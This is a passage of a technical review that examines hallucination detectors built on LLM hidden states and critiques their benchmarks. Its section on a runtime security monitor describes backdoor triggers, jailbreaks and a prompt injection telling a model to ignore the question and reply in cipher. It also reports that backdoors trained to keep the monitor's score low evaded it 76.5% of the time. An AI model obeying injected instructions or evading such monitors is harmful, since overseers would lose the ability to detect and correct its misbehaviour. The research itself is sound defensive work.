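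*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) later tested the length and angle measures separately on three models that write long reasoning texts: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, a 2025 mathematics competition and route planning. Relative length had an average AUROC of 0.58, with a spread of 0.17 across models and tasks, and relative angle averaged 0.67, with a spread of 0.14. With so wide a spread, relative length probably falls below chance for some combinations of model and task, as CoE-R did with Qwen1.5-7B. Measuring movement from token to token on the same texts gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74.

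### ICR Probe

Chain-of-Embedding measures the size of each step but not where it came from. ICR Probe, one of the baselines that TriLens beat, estimates whether each update came from attention or the feed-forward part. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, reject the obvious method of dividing attention's update by the total, because the feed-forward part receives attention's output and may simply reinforce what attention has already added.

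They compare two lists instead. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the first list is the attention that the token pays to each token $j$ in the context, averaged over all attention heads. The second measures how far the update $\Delta h_i = h_i^{\ell} - h_i^{\ell-1}$ points towards each of those tokens' hidden states:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\Delta h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert}$$

A true projection onto $h_j$ would divide by the length of $h_j$, but both the formula and the algorithm in the paper divide by the length of $h_i$. A softmax turns each list into a probability distribution. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, computed over the 20 tokens that receive the most attention. A low score means the update points towards the tokens that attention selected, so attention probably drove it. A high score suggests the feed-forward part contributed something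 of its own.

Averaging over tokens leaves one number per layer, or 32 for Llama-3-8B. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters, trained on labelled answers, uses these numbers to classify each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each of four datasets. The strongest competitor was SAPLMA, a classifier that takes the whole hidden state at a single layer as input and has about seven times as many parameters.

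| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ICR Probe | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ICR Probe | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | SAPLMA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | ICR Probe | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

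ICR Probe had the higher AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations, and its average lead across all twelve was 0.025. Both losses were on TriviaQA, which Zhang and colleagues used without source passages. That makes sense for a score based on how the model uses its context, although ICR Probe also had the higher AUROC on TriviaQA with Gemma-2-9B. As with other supplied answers, the wording of those in HaluEval may reveal which are hallucinated, so the scores on that dataset are less certain.

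Most of the signal remains without the comparison to attention. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention list with a uniform one for Gemma-2-9B, the score measured only how evenly the update was spread over the context tokens, and AUROC fell by just 0.03 to 0.06. The choice of layers mattered more. Removing the middle third reduced performance most on three of the four datasets, while on HaluEval the final third mattered most. Using all layers also beat using the best one, by a margin that varied widely. For Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval, the best single layer scored 0.77 without a classifier, against 0.80 for the full probe.

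The patterns the network learns transfer only partly to other datasets. Zhang and colleagues state that AUROC stayed above 0.6 when they trained on one dataset and tested on another, but their printed results for Llama-3-8B include 0.57 for training on SQuAD and 0.59 for training on HotpotQA, both tested on TriviaQA.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe on individual tokens to see where its signal came from. In one example, a model gave the area of a business district as "18.5 hectares", when the correct figure was 100 hectares. The probe rated "hectares" as only 4% likely to be correct, which they count as a success. But hectares was the right unit, and the probe gave the digit 8 in the wrong number a rating of 99%. It also tended to give high ratings to full stops and words such as "The", whether or not the answer was true. The probe seems to detect that an answer is wrong without locating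 the error.

### Velocity and acceleration

*Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics* (LSD) is the most direct test of whether false statements take a more erratic path. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Mir (2025) predicted that true content would follow a smooth, converging path and that hallucinations would oscillate and drift.

The method takes the average hidden state at each layer and also an embedding of the same text from a separate sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Two small networks map both into a shared space and scale them to length 1. Call the results $u_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ and $e$ for the encoder. With $d_\ell = u_{\ell+1} - u_\ell$ for the step between layers, the measures are:

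$$\text{alignment } a_\ell = u_\ell \cdot e \qquad \text{velocity } v_\ell = \lVert d_\ell \rVert \qquad \text{acceleration} = \frac{d_\ell \cdot d_{\ell+1}}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert \, \lVert d_{\ell+1} \rVert}$$

"Acceleration" is close to 1 when the path keeps its direction and negative when it doubles back, so it measures how steady the path's direction is more than ordinary acceleration. Convergence is the change in alignment from one layer to the next, $a_{\ell+1} - a_\ell$.

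Mir tested the method on GPT-2, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, using 1,000 supplied answers from TruthfulQA and from invented pairs such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and the same sentence with 150°C. A logistic regression on the measures reached an AUROC of 0.96. The measures of movement, however, contributed almost nothing:

| Average over answers | True | False |
|---|---|---|
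| Velocity | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Acceleration | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Alignment at the last layer | 0.855 | −0.285 |

Mir concludes that the important difference is direction towards the truth, not speed, but the training method suggests another reading. Training uses the labels to push alignment towards 1 for true statements and below zero for false ones, so successful training itself produces a large gap in alignment. The encoder doesn't provide an independent standard of truth either, because it embeds the statement being examined rather than a correct answer. The 0.96 therefore measures how well a trained classifier performs on supplied text.

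False statements did oscillate slightly more in a second analysis of 500 examples, by half a standard deviation. That would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width. True statements converged later, at layer 8.2 on average against 4.3 for false ones, but convergence also depends on the trained alignment. Mir's comparison with other detectors is hard to interpret because the table for TruthfulQA alone lists the same 0.959 that another table gives for the mixed dataset.

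### Departures from a clean baseline

A monitor can also learn what normal movement looks like and flag whatever differs from it. This requires examples of ordinary use but no examples of failure.

Before their work on Chain-of-Embedding, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the path through the layers to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), they trained Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL on simple arithmetic word problems and then gave them other kinds of mathematics. In Llama-2-7B, the average hidden state moved little until about layer 20, then began to move more. On familiar problems this movement died down within a few layers, which they called "early stabilization", while on unfamiliar ones it stayed high.

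Their score, trajectory volatility, measures how far each state lies from the familiar ones, and how much that distance jumps between layers:

$$f(h_\ell) = (h_\ell - \mu_\ell)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (h_\ell - \mu_\ell) \qquad S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lvert f(h_\ell) - f(h_{\ell-1}) \rvert$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance of familiar states at layer $\ell$. The quantity $f$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations relative to the normal variation in each direction. On Llama-2-7B, the score separated competition problems from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.99, and other word problems with 0.93. The best alternatives reached 0.86 and 0.60. But the score's correlation with whether the answer was right was only about 0.15, so it detects unfamiliar questions rather than wrong answers.

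Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to security. Their monitor examines the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. At each layer it takes the difference $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ and compares every one of its thousands of numbers with the mean and standard deviation from 200 clean examples:

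$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

A shift of 1 in a number that normally varies by 0.1 thus counts as much as a shift of 10 in a number that normally varies by 1. The monitor puts the layer scores on a common scale, as a list $z$, and combines them into one distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar z)^\top P \, (z - \bar z)}$$

The matrix $P$ is the inverse of the covariance between layers. With only 200 examples and up to 48 layers, a direct estimate of the covariance would be noisy, so Min and colleagues use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler form. They set the threshold so that $D$ should exceed it for a tenth of clean prompts. When $D$ exceeds the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message instead of the model's answer.

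Min and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The first was the backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that makes the model misbehave. With the monitor in place, backdoor attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. Including two compromised models that misbehaved even without their triggers raises the last two rates to 6.8% and 9.4%. Min and colleagues also compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3-8B, including logit-lens rank and attention entropy, and found that the difference between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones.

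The other attacks were jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model is processing. The monitor caught 92% to 100% of one common type of role-play jailbreak, and every injection written in ordinary language. In one example, an email about a $600 payment scored 3.5 on Llama-3-8B, below the threshold of 5.2. Adding an instruction to ignore the question and reply in cipher raised the score to 19. The monitor caught only 43% of cases on Llama-3-8B when code was injected among questions about code.

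The monitor also blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests, above the target of 10%. Its clean examples must come from the same kind of use as the prompts it checks, because a baseline built on general instructions did not carry over to email or code. It also flagged harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. These results are consistent with the monitor detecting unusual prompts. An attacker who knows the method can partly evade it. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep $D$ low, one of three types got past the monitor 76.5% of the time.

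The same monitor performed close to chance at detecting wrong answers. Min and colleagues tested it on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with clean examples drawn from the same dataset, and its AUROC was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for Gemma-2-9B. They had expected this, because a question that a model gets wrong need not look unusual. They also found that the layer scores were more uneven for wrong answers in Llama-3-8B, and suggest building a detector on that difference. But the difference was borderline in Qwen2.5-7B and absent in Gemma-2-9B.

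### Which faults the geometry responds to

All these methods lump many kinds of bad answer together. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* to separate them. They built answers from a template, changed one property at a time, and fed the answers to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list.

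Yeats and colleagues illustrate the faults with the question "What is 4 x 3?". A wrong answer is 15, an underconfident one is "maybe 12", an incoherent one gives 11 and then 12, and an incomplete one stops before the number. An irrelevant answer solves 4 x 3 when the question was 27 x 59.

They tested three statistics, each computed at a single layer. These describe how the tokens' hidden states or attention are arranged at that layer, not how they move to the next one. The hidden score and matrix entropy both start from the $m \times m$ table of products between the hidden states of the $m$ tokens. If $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues, which measure the spread along each independent direction, and $q_i$ is each one's share of their total, then

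$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \lambda_i \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i$$

The hidden score measures the volume that the states span, and matrix entropy measures how evenly they spread over the available directions. The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. The table shows AUROC for the most severe version of each fault.

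| Fault | Questions | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number | History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number | Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number | All three mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Underconfident | All three mixed | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | All three mixed | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
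| Incoherent | All three mixed | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | All three mixed | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each entry. Irrelevant answers are also much easier to detect than wrong ones, so a geometric detector could score well on a dataset whose false answers tend to be irrelevant, even if it detects factual errors poorly. The hidden score and attention score almost always rank incoherent answers as *better* than correct ones, so a monitor that raises an alarm on high values would miss them.

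Length may explain some of the extreme scores, because the incoherent answers repeat the whole sentence and the incomplete ones cut it short. Matrix entropy can be at most $\log m$, so longer texts can reach higher values. This is consistent with matrix entropy's perfect score on incoherent answers and its poor score on incomplete ones. Repetition also produces nearly identical hidden states, which shrinks the volume that the hidden score measures.

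Mixing subjects lowers AUROC because each subject has its own typical score. If right answers score 10 in multiplication and 20 in history, and wrong answers score one point more in each, the ranking within either subject is perfect. When the two are combined, a wrong multiplication answer at 11 appears more likely to be right than a right history answer at 20, and AUROC drops to 0.75. In the experiment, scores differed much more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a single threshold for a general-purpose chatbot would mostly separate answers by topic.

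### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Yeats and colleagues remove the subject's typical level by comparing each answer with slightly altered copies of itself. They locate the number in the answer, make six copies with 5, 2 or 1 added or subtracted, and run each copy through the model. If $f$ is the statistic, $\mu$ its mean over the copies and $\sigma$ its standard deviation over them, the normalised score is

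$$f^* = \frac{f(\text{answer}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and three altered copies score 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. The mean of the copies is 2.4 and their standard deviation is 0.16, so $f^*$ is about −2.4. If a change of subject raised all four scores by 10, $f^*$ would stay the same. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, but there is no reason to expect a wrong answer's score to differ much from those of its copies.

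On the mixed questions, with the smallest errors, the hidden score and matrix entropy rose from about 0.55 to 0.96, and the attention score rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The hidden states contained information about the right answer, but differences between subjects had masked it.

Normalisation makes a geometric monitor much less simple, because each of the six altered copies requires an extra pass through the model. It is also harder to choose alterations for a sentence about the causes of a war than for a number, which can be replaced with a nearby one. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could find the part of the answer to alter, but this would require more computation. The method also resembles using the model to pick the most plausible of seven candidate answers. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the seven would be simpler, but the experiment compares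 the normalised scores only with the raw ones.

The test also supplied the answers. The model had not generated 15 as the product of 4 and 3, and it could probably have given the right answer itself. When a model makes its own mistake, the wrong number is often the one it assigned the highest probability. That number may then stand out from its neighbours just as a correct answer does, and the normalised score would miss the error.

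## Trained probes and what remains of their scores under controls

A geometric formula measures a property of the hidden states that was chosen in advance. A probe learns which properties matter from labelled answers, and usually scores much higher. But it can also learn any other difference between the right and wrong answers in its training data, such as length, phrasing or who wrote them. An AUROC above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects errors until someone has checked what it learned.

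### Building a probe

Most later work is compared with SAPLMA, a probe trained on simple statements by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They made true sentences from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, and false ones by substituting a value from another row. For example, a true sentence gave hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and its false version gave it as 34. ChatGPT generated sentences for a sixth topic, well-known scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked. The full dataset has 6,084 labelled sentences.

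Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence to OPT-6.7B and Llama-2 7B, recorded the hidden state at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict the label. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about cities, for example. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama-2. With OPT, the 20th of the 32 layers worked best, and the last layer reached only 64%. As a check that many later studies omit, they also trained the same network on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Its accuracy was 54%, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about the label.

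Later probes mostly replace the neural network with logistic regression. The builder still has to choose a layer, a token and a way to stop the probe from memorising its training data. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) measured how much each choice matters for detecting whether source documents support an answer. With hidden states from Qwen2.5-14B, averaging over all the tokens of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.80. The second-last token alone gave 0.70, and the last token of the prompt gave 0.52. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08 across four models.

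Memorising is a danger because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and labelled answers are scarce. With one weight per number, a probe can find a combination that happens to fit every training example. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. For $N$ training answers with hidden states $h_i$ and labels $y_i$, the optimiser minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{loss}\big(y_i,\ \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

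where the loss is large when the score disagrees with the label. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, so the probe relies on patterns that many examples share. This is L2 regularisation. With a weak penalty, the Qwen2.5-14B probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its own training answers and 0.80 on new ones. Rathmayr and colleagues raised the second figure to 0.89 by reducing each hidden state to 512 numbers before fitting the probe. Tuning the penalty worked about as well.

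### Semantic entropy and probes that predict it

All these probes need someone to label answers as right or wrong. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring how much a model's answers to one question disagree. The model answers several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually by asking a language model whether each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

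$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. If six answers say Canberra in various wordings, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne, the entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten say Canberra in different wordings, the entropy is 0. Counting each wording separately would give 3.32 bits. The entropy is also 0 if all ten say Sydney, so the method misses errors that the model makes consistently.

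Generating the extra answers takes five to ten times the computation of answering once. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a probe that needs only one pass through the model at run time. For training, the model answers each question several times, and the entropy of its answers is labeled high or low. Logistic regression then learns to predict that label from a hidden state. The probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict high entropy before the model generates an answer.

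Testing this method on supplied answers is unfair because semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty about a question. If a benchmark supplies one right and one false answer to the same question, the entropy is the same for both. Even a perfect prediction of the entropy would then score exactly 0.5, however useful it might be on the model's own answers.

### The direction between the averages

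*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* examines what a supervised probe detects in hidden states. The study supplied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with answers from TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on source texts. The mean shift is the difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ between the average hidden states of the hallucinated and the factual answers.

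Scoring each answer only by its position along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression on the full hidden state with a strong L2 penalty gave 0.952. Removing $\delta$ lowered the AUROC to 0.499, but this is weak evidence that the signal is simple. The removal gives the two groups the same average hidden state, so any linear classifier also gives them the same average score. An AUROC near 0.5 was therefore almost inevitable, as it would be in any dataset that a linear probe can separate. Better evidence is that a neural network trained on the same states differed from logistic regression by at most 0.002 AUROC in all nine combinations.

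If everything outside $\delta$ is useless alone, it may seem odd that the full hidden state scores so much higher. The other directions help by cancelling noise. Imagine a number that is 1 higher on average for false answers but also swings by 5 with the subject of the question. A second number swings with the subject in the same way and has the same average for both groups. The second number alone can't detect false answers, but subtracting it from the first removes the swing and leaves the difference of 1. Linear discriminant analysis makes this correction with the weights

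$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within each group. Estimating $\Sigma$ for about 4,000 numbers is difficult, but a version that stabilises the estimate reached 0.920. That closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

The study also compared plain regression with twelve more elaborate designs, several based on the hidden state's path through the layers. The table gives some of the averages, along with CLAP's average. CLAP is a published probe that learns which layers to attend to.

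| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shape of the curve of hidden-state lengths across layers (12 numbers) | 0.773 |
| Length ratios and angles between neighbouring layers | 0.798 |
| Differences between neighbouring layers | 0.810 |
| An early, a middle and a late layer joined together | 0.870 |
| All layers, combined by learned attention (CLAP) | 0.928 |
| The middle layer alone | 0.941 |
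| The best single layer | 0.952 |
| Average of the probes for the five best layers | 0.954 |

Measures of the path alone did much worse than a single hidden state, but the comparison somewhat favors the single state. A probe on three joined layers scored below one on the middle layer alone, probably because it had too many weights to fit, since the joined layers presumably include the middle one. Stronger regularization raised one last-layer probe from 0.889 to 0.921, and it might have helped some of the elaborate designs as much. The table's second row imitates ICR Probe without its attention data. The table also doesn't show whether adding the shape of the path to a full hidden state would help.

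The learned direction is also specific to its dataset. The cosine between the mean shifts of two datasets, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.12. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, it was 0.85. The study concludes that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a style and a way of producing false answers, so a direction that tracks style would give the same result. Answer length alone scored at most 0.61, which rules out length as the main explanation but does not rule out phrasing. In a transfer test with Mistral-7B, probes adapted to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

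The most important limit appeared in a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA questions, where a probe trained on supplied answers did not transfer to answers the model wrote itself. The probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the direction it learned scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, of which 447 were factual and 370 hallucinated. The mean shift computed from the model's own answers was nearly orthogonal to that direction (cosine −0.095). The probe had learned something other than a signal of error in the model's own answers, though hidden states may still contain one.

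### Twenty-two detectors compared

Hussain and Kantarcioglu made the broadest attempt to separate real detection from the effects of supplied answers. They tested 22 methods on six sets of answers, and ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B. On eleven other models, from the 3.8B Phi-4-mini to Qwen2.5-72B, they ran only the main probes and one sampling method, and only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench, a set of questions with source texts.

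They classed HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set as teacher-forced because the answers came with the data. They classed HaluBench and RAGTruth as live. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from source documents, and people marked the unsupported passages. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
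|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, no model | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT (differences between four layers) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Upper layers joined, no differences | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA (one layer, last token) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| HaloScope (learns from unlabelled answers) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
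| SelfCheckGPT (compares ten extra answers) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM (supervised, with a special prompt) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

They drew three conclusions from these results. High scores on HaluEval reflect how the benchmark was built. On HaluBench, supervised probes on the upper layers work, while methods without labels stay near chance. No method works on RAGTruth, where all of them score between 0.43 and 0.57.

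The last two statements are stronger than their own table supports. Several methods without labels scored 0.67 or 0.68 on HaluBench, which is weak but clearly above chance. On RAGTruth, the variance method scored 0.78 and PRISM 0.39, both outside the stated range. The 0.78 calls for caution, though, because the same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to popular myths, which a model repeats with little variation. But their variance method trains on labels, so it should have learned that low variance indicated false answers there. DRIFT's scores on the medical set also conflict, with 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table of verified scores.

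### What the text baseline shows

The text comparison represents each answer by its word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily (a standard method called TF-IDF), and takes the cosine between two answers:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(\text{hallucinated answer}),\ \text{tfidf}(\text{reference answer})\big)$$

As printed, the formula gives one value per question, so it can't rank the correct answer above the false one. The program presumably compares each answer with the reference, but the reference is the correct answer, so the correct answer matches it perfectly. A baseline that is given the correct answer can score 0.98 even if correct and false answers don't differ in style, so the score does not prove that HaluEval's wording reveals the labels.

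*HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to write its hallucinated answers, instructing it to make them plausible but false. It took the correct answers to its factual questions from an older dataset, HotpotQA. The correct and false answers therefore have different authors, so a probe can score well by recognising the author without detecting whether the answer is true.

DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote the answers itself, which fits this explanation. But part of the drop may come from the task being harder, since a model's own mistakes are often the answers it assigns the highest probability.

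*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) uses the same design and also reports very high scores, with AUROCs of up to 0.986. Its detector summarises the hidden states at every sampled layer and feeds the sequence of summaries to a transformer. The experiments used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with HaluEval and TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the correct answers all came from the dataset and Gemma-2-2B wrote all the false ones, so the detector could learn to tell Gemma's writing from a reference answer. Translating the same pairs into French, Bangla and Amharic doesn't remove the problem, since a short reference answer and a model's sentence still differ after translation.

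### Differences between layers or the layers themselves

DRIFT tests directly whether movement between layers contains more information than the layers themselves. Hussain and Kantarcioglu take the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, which in Llama-3.3-70B are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 of 80. They average each over the tokens of the answer. For each of the six pairs of layers $a$ and $b$ they then record

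$$\phi_{ab} = \Big[\, h_b - h_a,\ \ \cos(h_a, h_b),\ \ \lVert h_b - h_a \rVert \,\Big]$$

Each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so the six blocks contain 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers, which go into a regularised logistic regression.

The control version, DRIFT-concat, joins the averaged hidden states end to end and leaves out the differences. According to its description, it uses only the first three of the four layers. Averaged over twelve models, DRIFT scored 0.879 on HaluBench and the control 0.883. On TruthfulQA, they scored 0.669 and 0.718. SAPLMA, which uses one layer and one token, scored 0.879 on HaluBench and 0.706 on TruthfulQA. Taking differences therefore didn't improve detection on HaluBench and made it worse on TruthfulQA.

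Algebra explains why a large gain was unlikely. A weighted difference is the difference of two weighted states:

$$w \cdot (h_b - h_a) = w \cdot h_b - w \cdot h_a$$

A linear probe on the joined layers can learn these weights itself, so it can already use any difference between those layers. A probe on the differences alone loses whatever all the layers share, because subtraction removes it. Only the cosines and distances are new, and they make up 12 of the 49,164 numbers. HalluShift, which uses only the cosine distance between two layers, scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench. Differences could still help a nonlinear classifier, or help when there is too little training data to learn the subtraction well.

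The depth of the layer affected probe scores more than the hidden state's movement between layers. On HaluBench, the score of a single-layer probe rose from 0.74 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.90 at 85%, and a probe on all four layers together reached 0.915.

### Where HaluBench's answers came from

The conclusion that supervised probes survive the controls depends on HaluBench being live, but *Lynx* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, does not describe it that way. HaluBench has about 15,000 examples from six sources. Four of these sources, covering finance, medicine and reading comprehension, supply about 1,000 examples each. In half of those examples, GPT-4o altered a correct answer just enough to contradict the source text. For example, an American football report mentions a 42-yard field goal by one team and a 41-yard field goal by the other, and the altered answer credits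 the longer kick to the wrong team.

The fifth source is RAGTruth, with 900 examples. The remaining 10,000 come from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu set aside as contaminated. If they drew their 500 examples at random, about two-thirds came from HaluEval. Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of the labelled answers, so HaluBench is a test on supplied answers.

Several of their results fit this. The text comparison scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although their summary of the two regimes puts it at about 0.50 for live data. Probes came close to their full score after training on 20 examples, which suggests a coarse difference between correct and false answers. Model size hardly mattered, with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini reaching 0.90 and the 70B model 0.91. On TruthfulQA, where knowledge should matter more, DRIFT's scores ranged from 0.59 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-72B.

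The score of 0.91 on HaluBench therefore does not show that probes work during live generation. It may still reflect more than style, because GPT-4o's alterations were deliberately small and could be checked against the source text.

### Answers the model wrote itself

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) provides a cleaner test of live generation. Three Qwen3 models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA), and a program checked each answer against the correct one. The probe was a logistic regression on one hidden state, with the layer chosen on separate validation data.

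| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain probe | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with prompt embeddings | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain probe | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, with prompt embeddings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain probe | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, with prompt embeddings | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Plain probes mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.82, far above chance but well below the 0.95 typical of supplied answers. The prompt embeddings are a few trainable vectors, often about five, inserted into the model's input. Training adjusts them together with the probe so that the unchanged model produces hidden states that are easier to classify. This helped in eight of the nine combinations. However, the inserted vectors alter the hidden states, so the system has to run the answer through the model a second time, and the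 detector loses the advantage of needing almost no extra computation.

The probe with prompt embeddings also worked before the answer was generated. Given only the prompt, it beat the plain probe, which had access to the answer, in eight of nine combinations. Much of what these detectors measure may therefore be the difficulty of the question.

Neither version worked on a kind of question it wasn't trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma-3-12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. The plain probe scored 0.51 to 0.57, and the version with prompt embeddings scored 0.52 to 0.63. Like a probe for supplied answers, a live probe therefore needs labelled answers from the application it will monitor.

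### The conflict over RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for hidden-state detectors. Five months later, Rathmayr and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the same dataset. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but differences between the two set-ups may explain it.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose hidden states the probe uses | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-3B, 7B and 14B; Llama-3.1-8B |
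| Precision of the model's weights | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Answers for training | 400 | 15,090 |
| Answers for testing | 100 | 2,700 |
| Numbers per answer given to the regression | 49,164 (DRIFT) or 8,192 (SAPLMA) | 512 |
| AUROC | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

RAGTruth's responses come from six models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. None of the models in the table wrote them, so both studies had one model process another's text, and who wrote the answers does not explain the difference between their results. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu had asked Llama-3.3-70B to write new answers, the human labels would still describe the old ones, and every detector would score near 0.5 for that reason alone.

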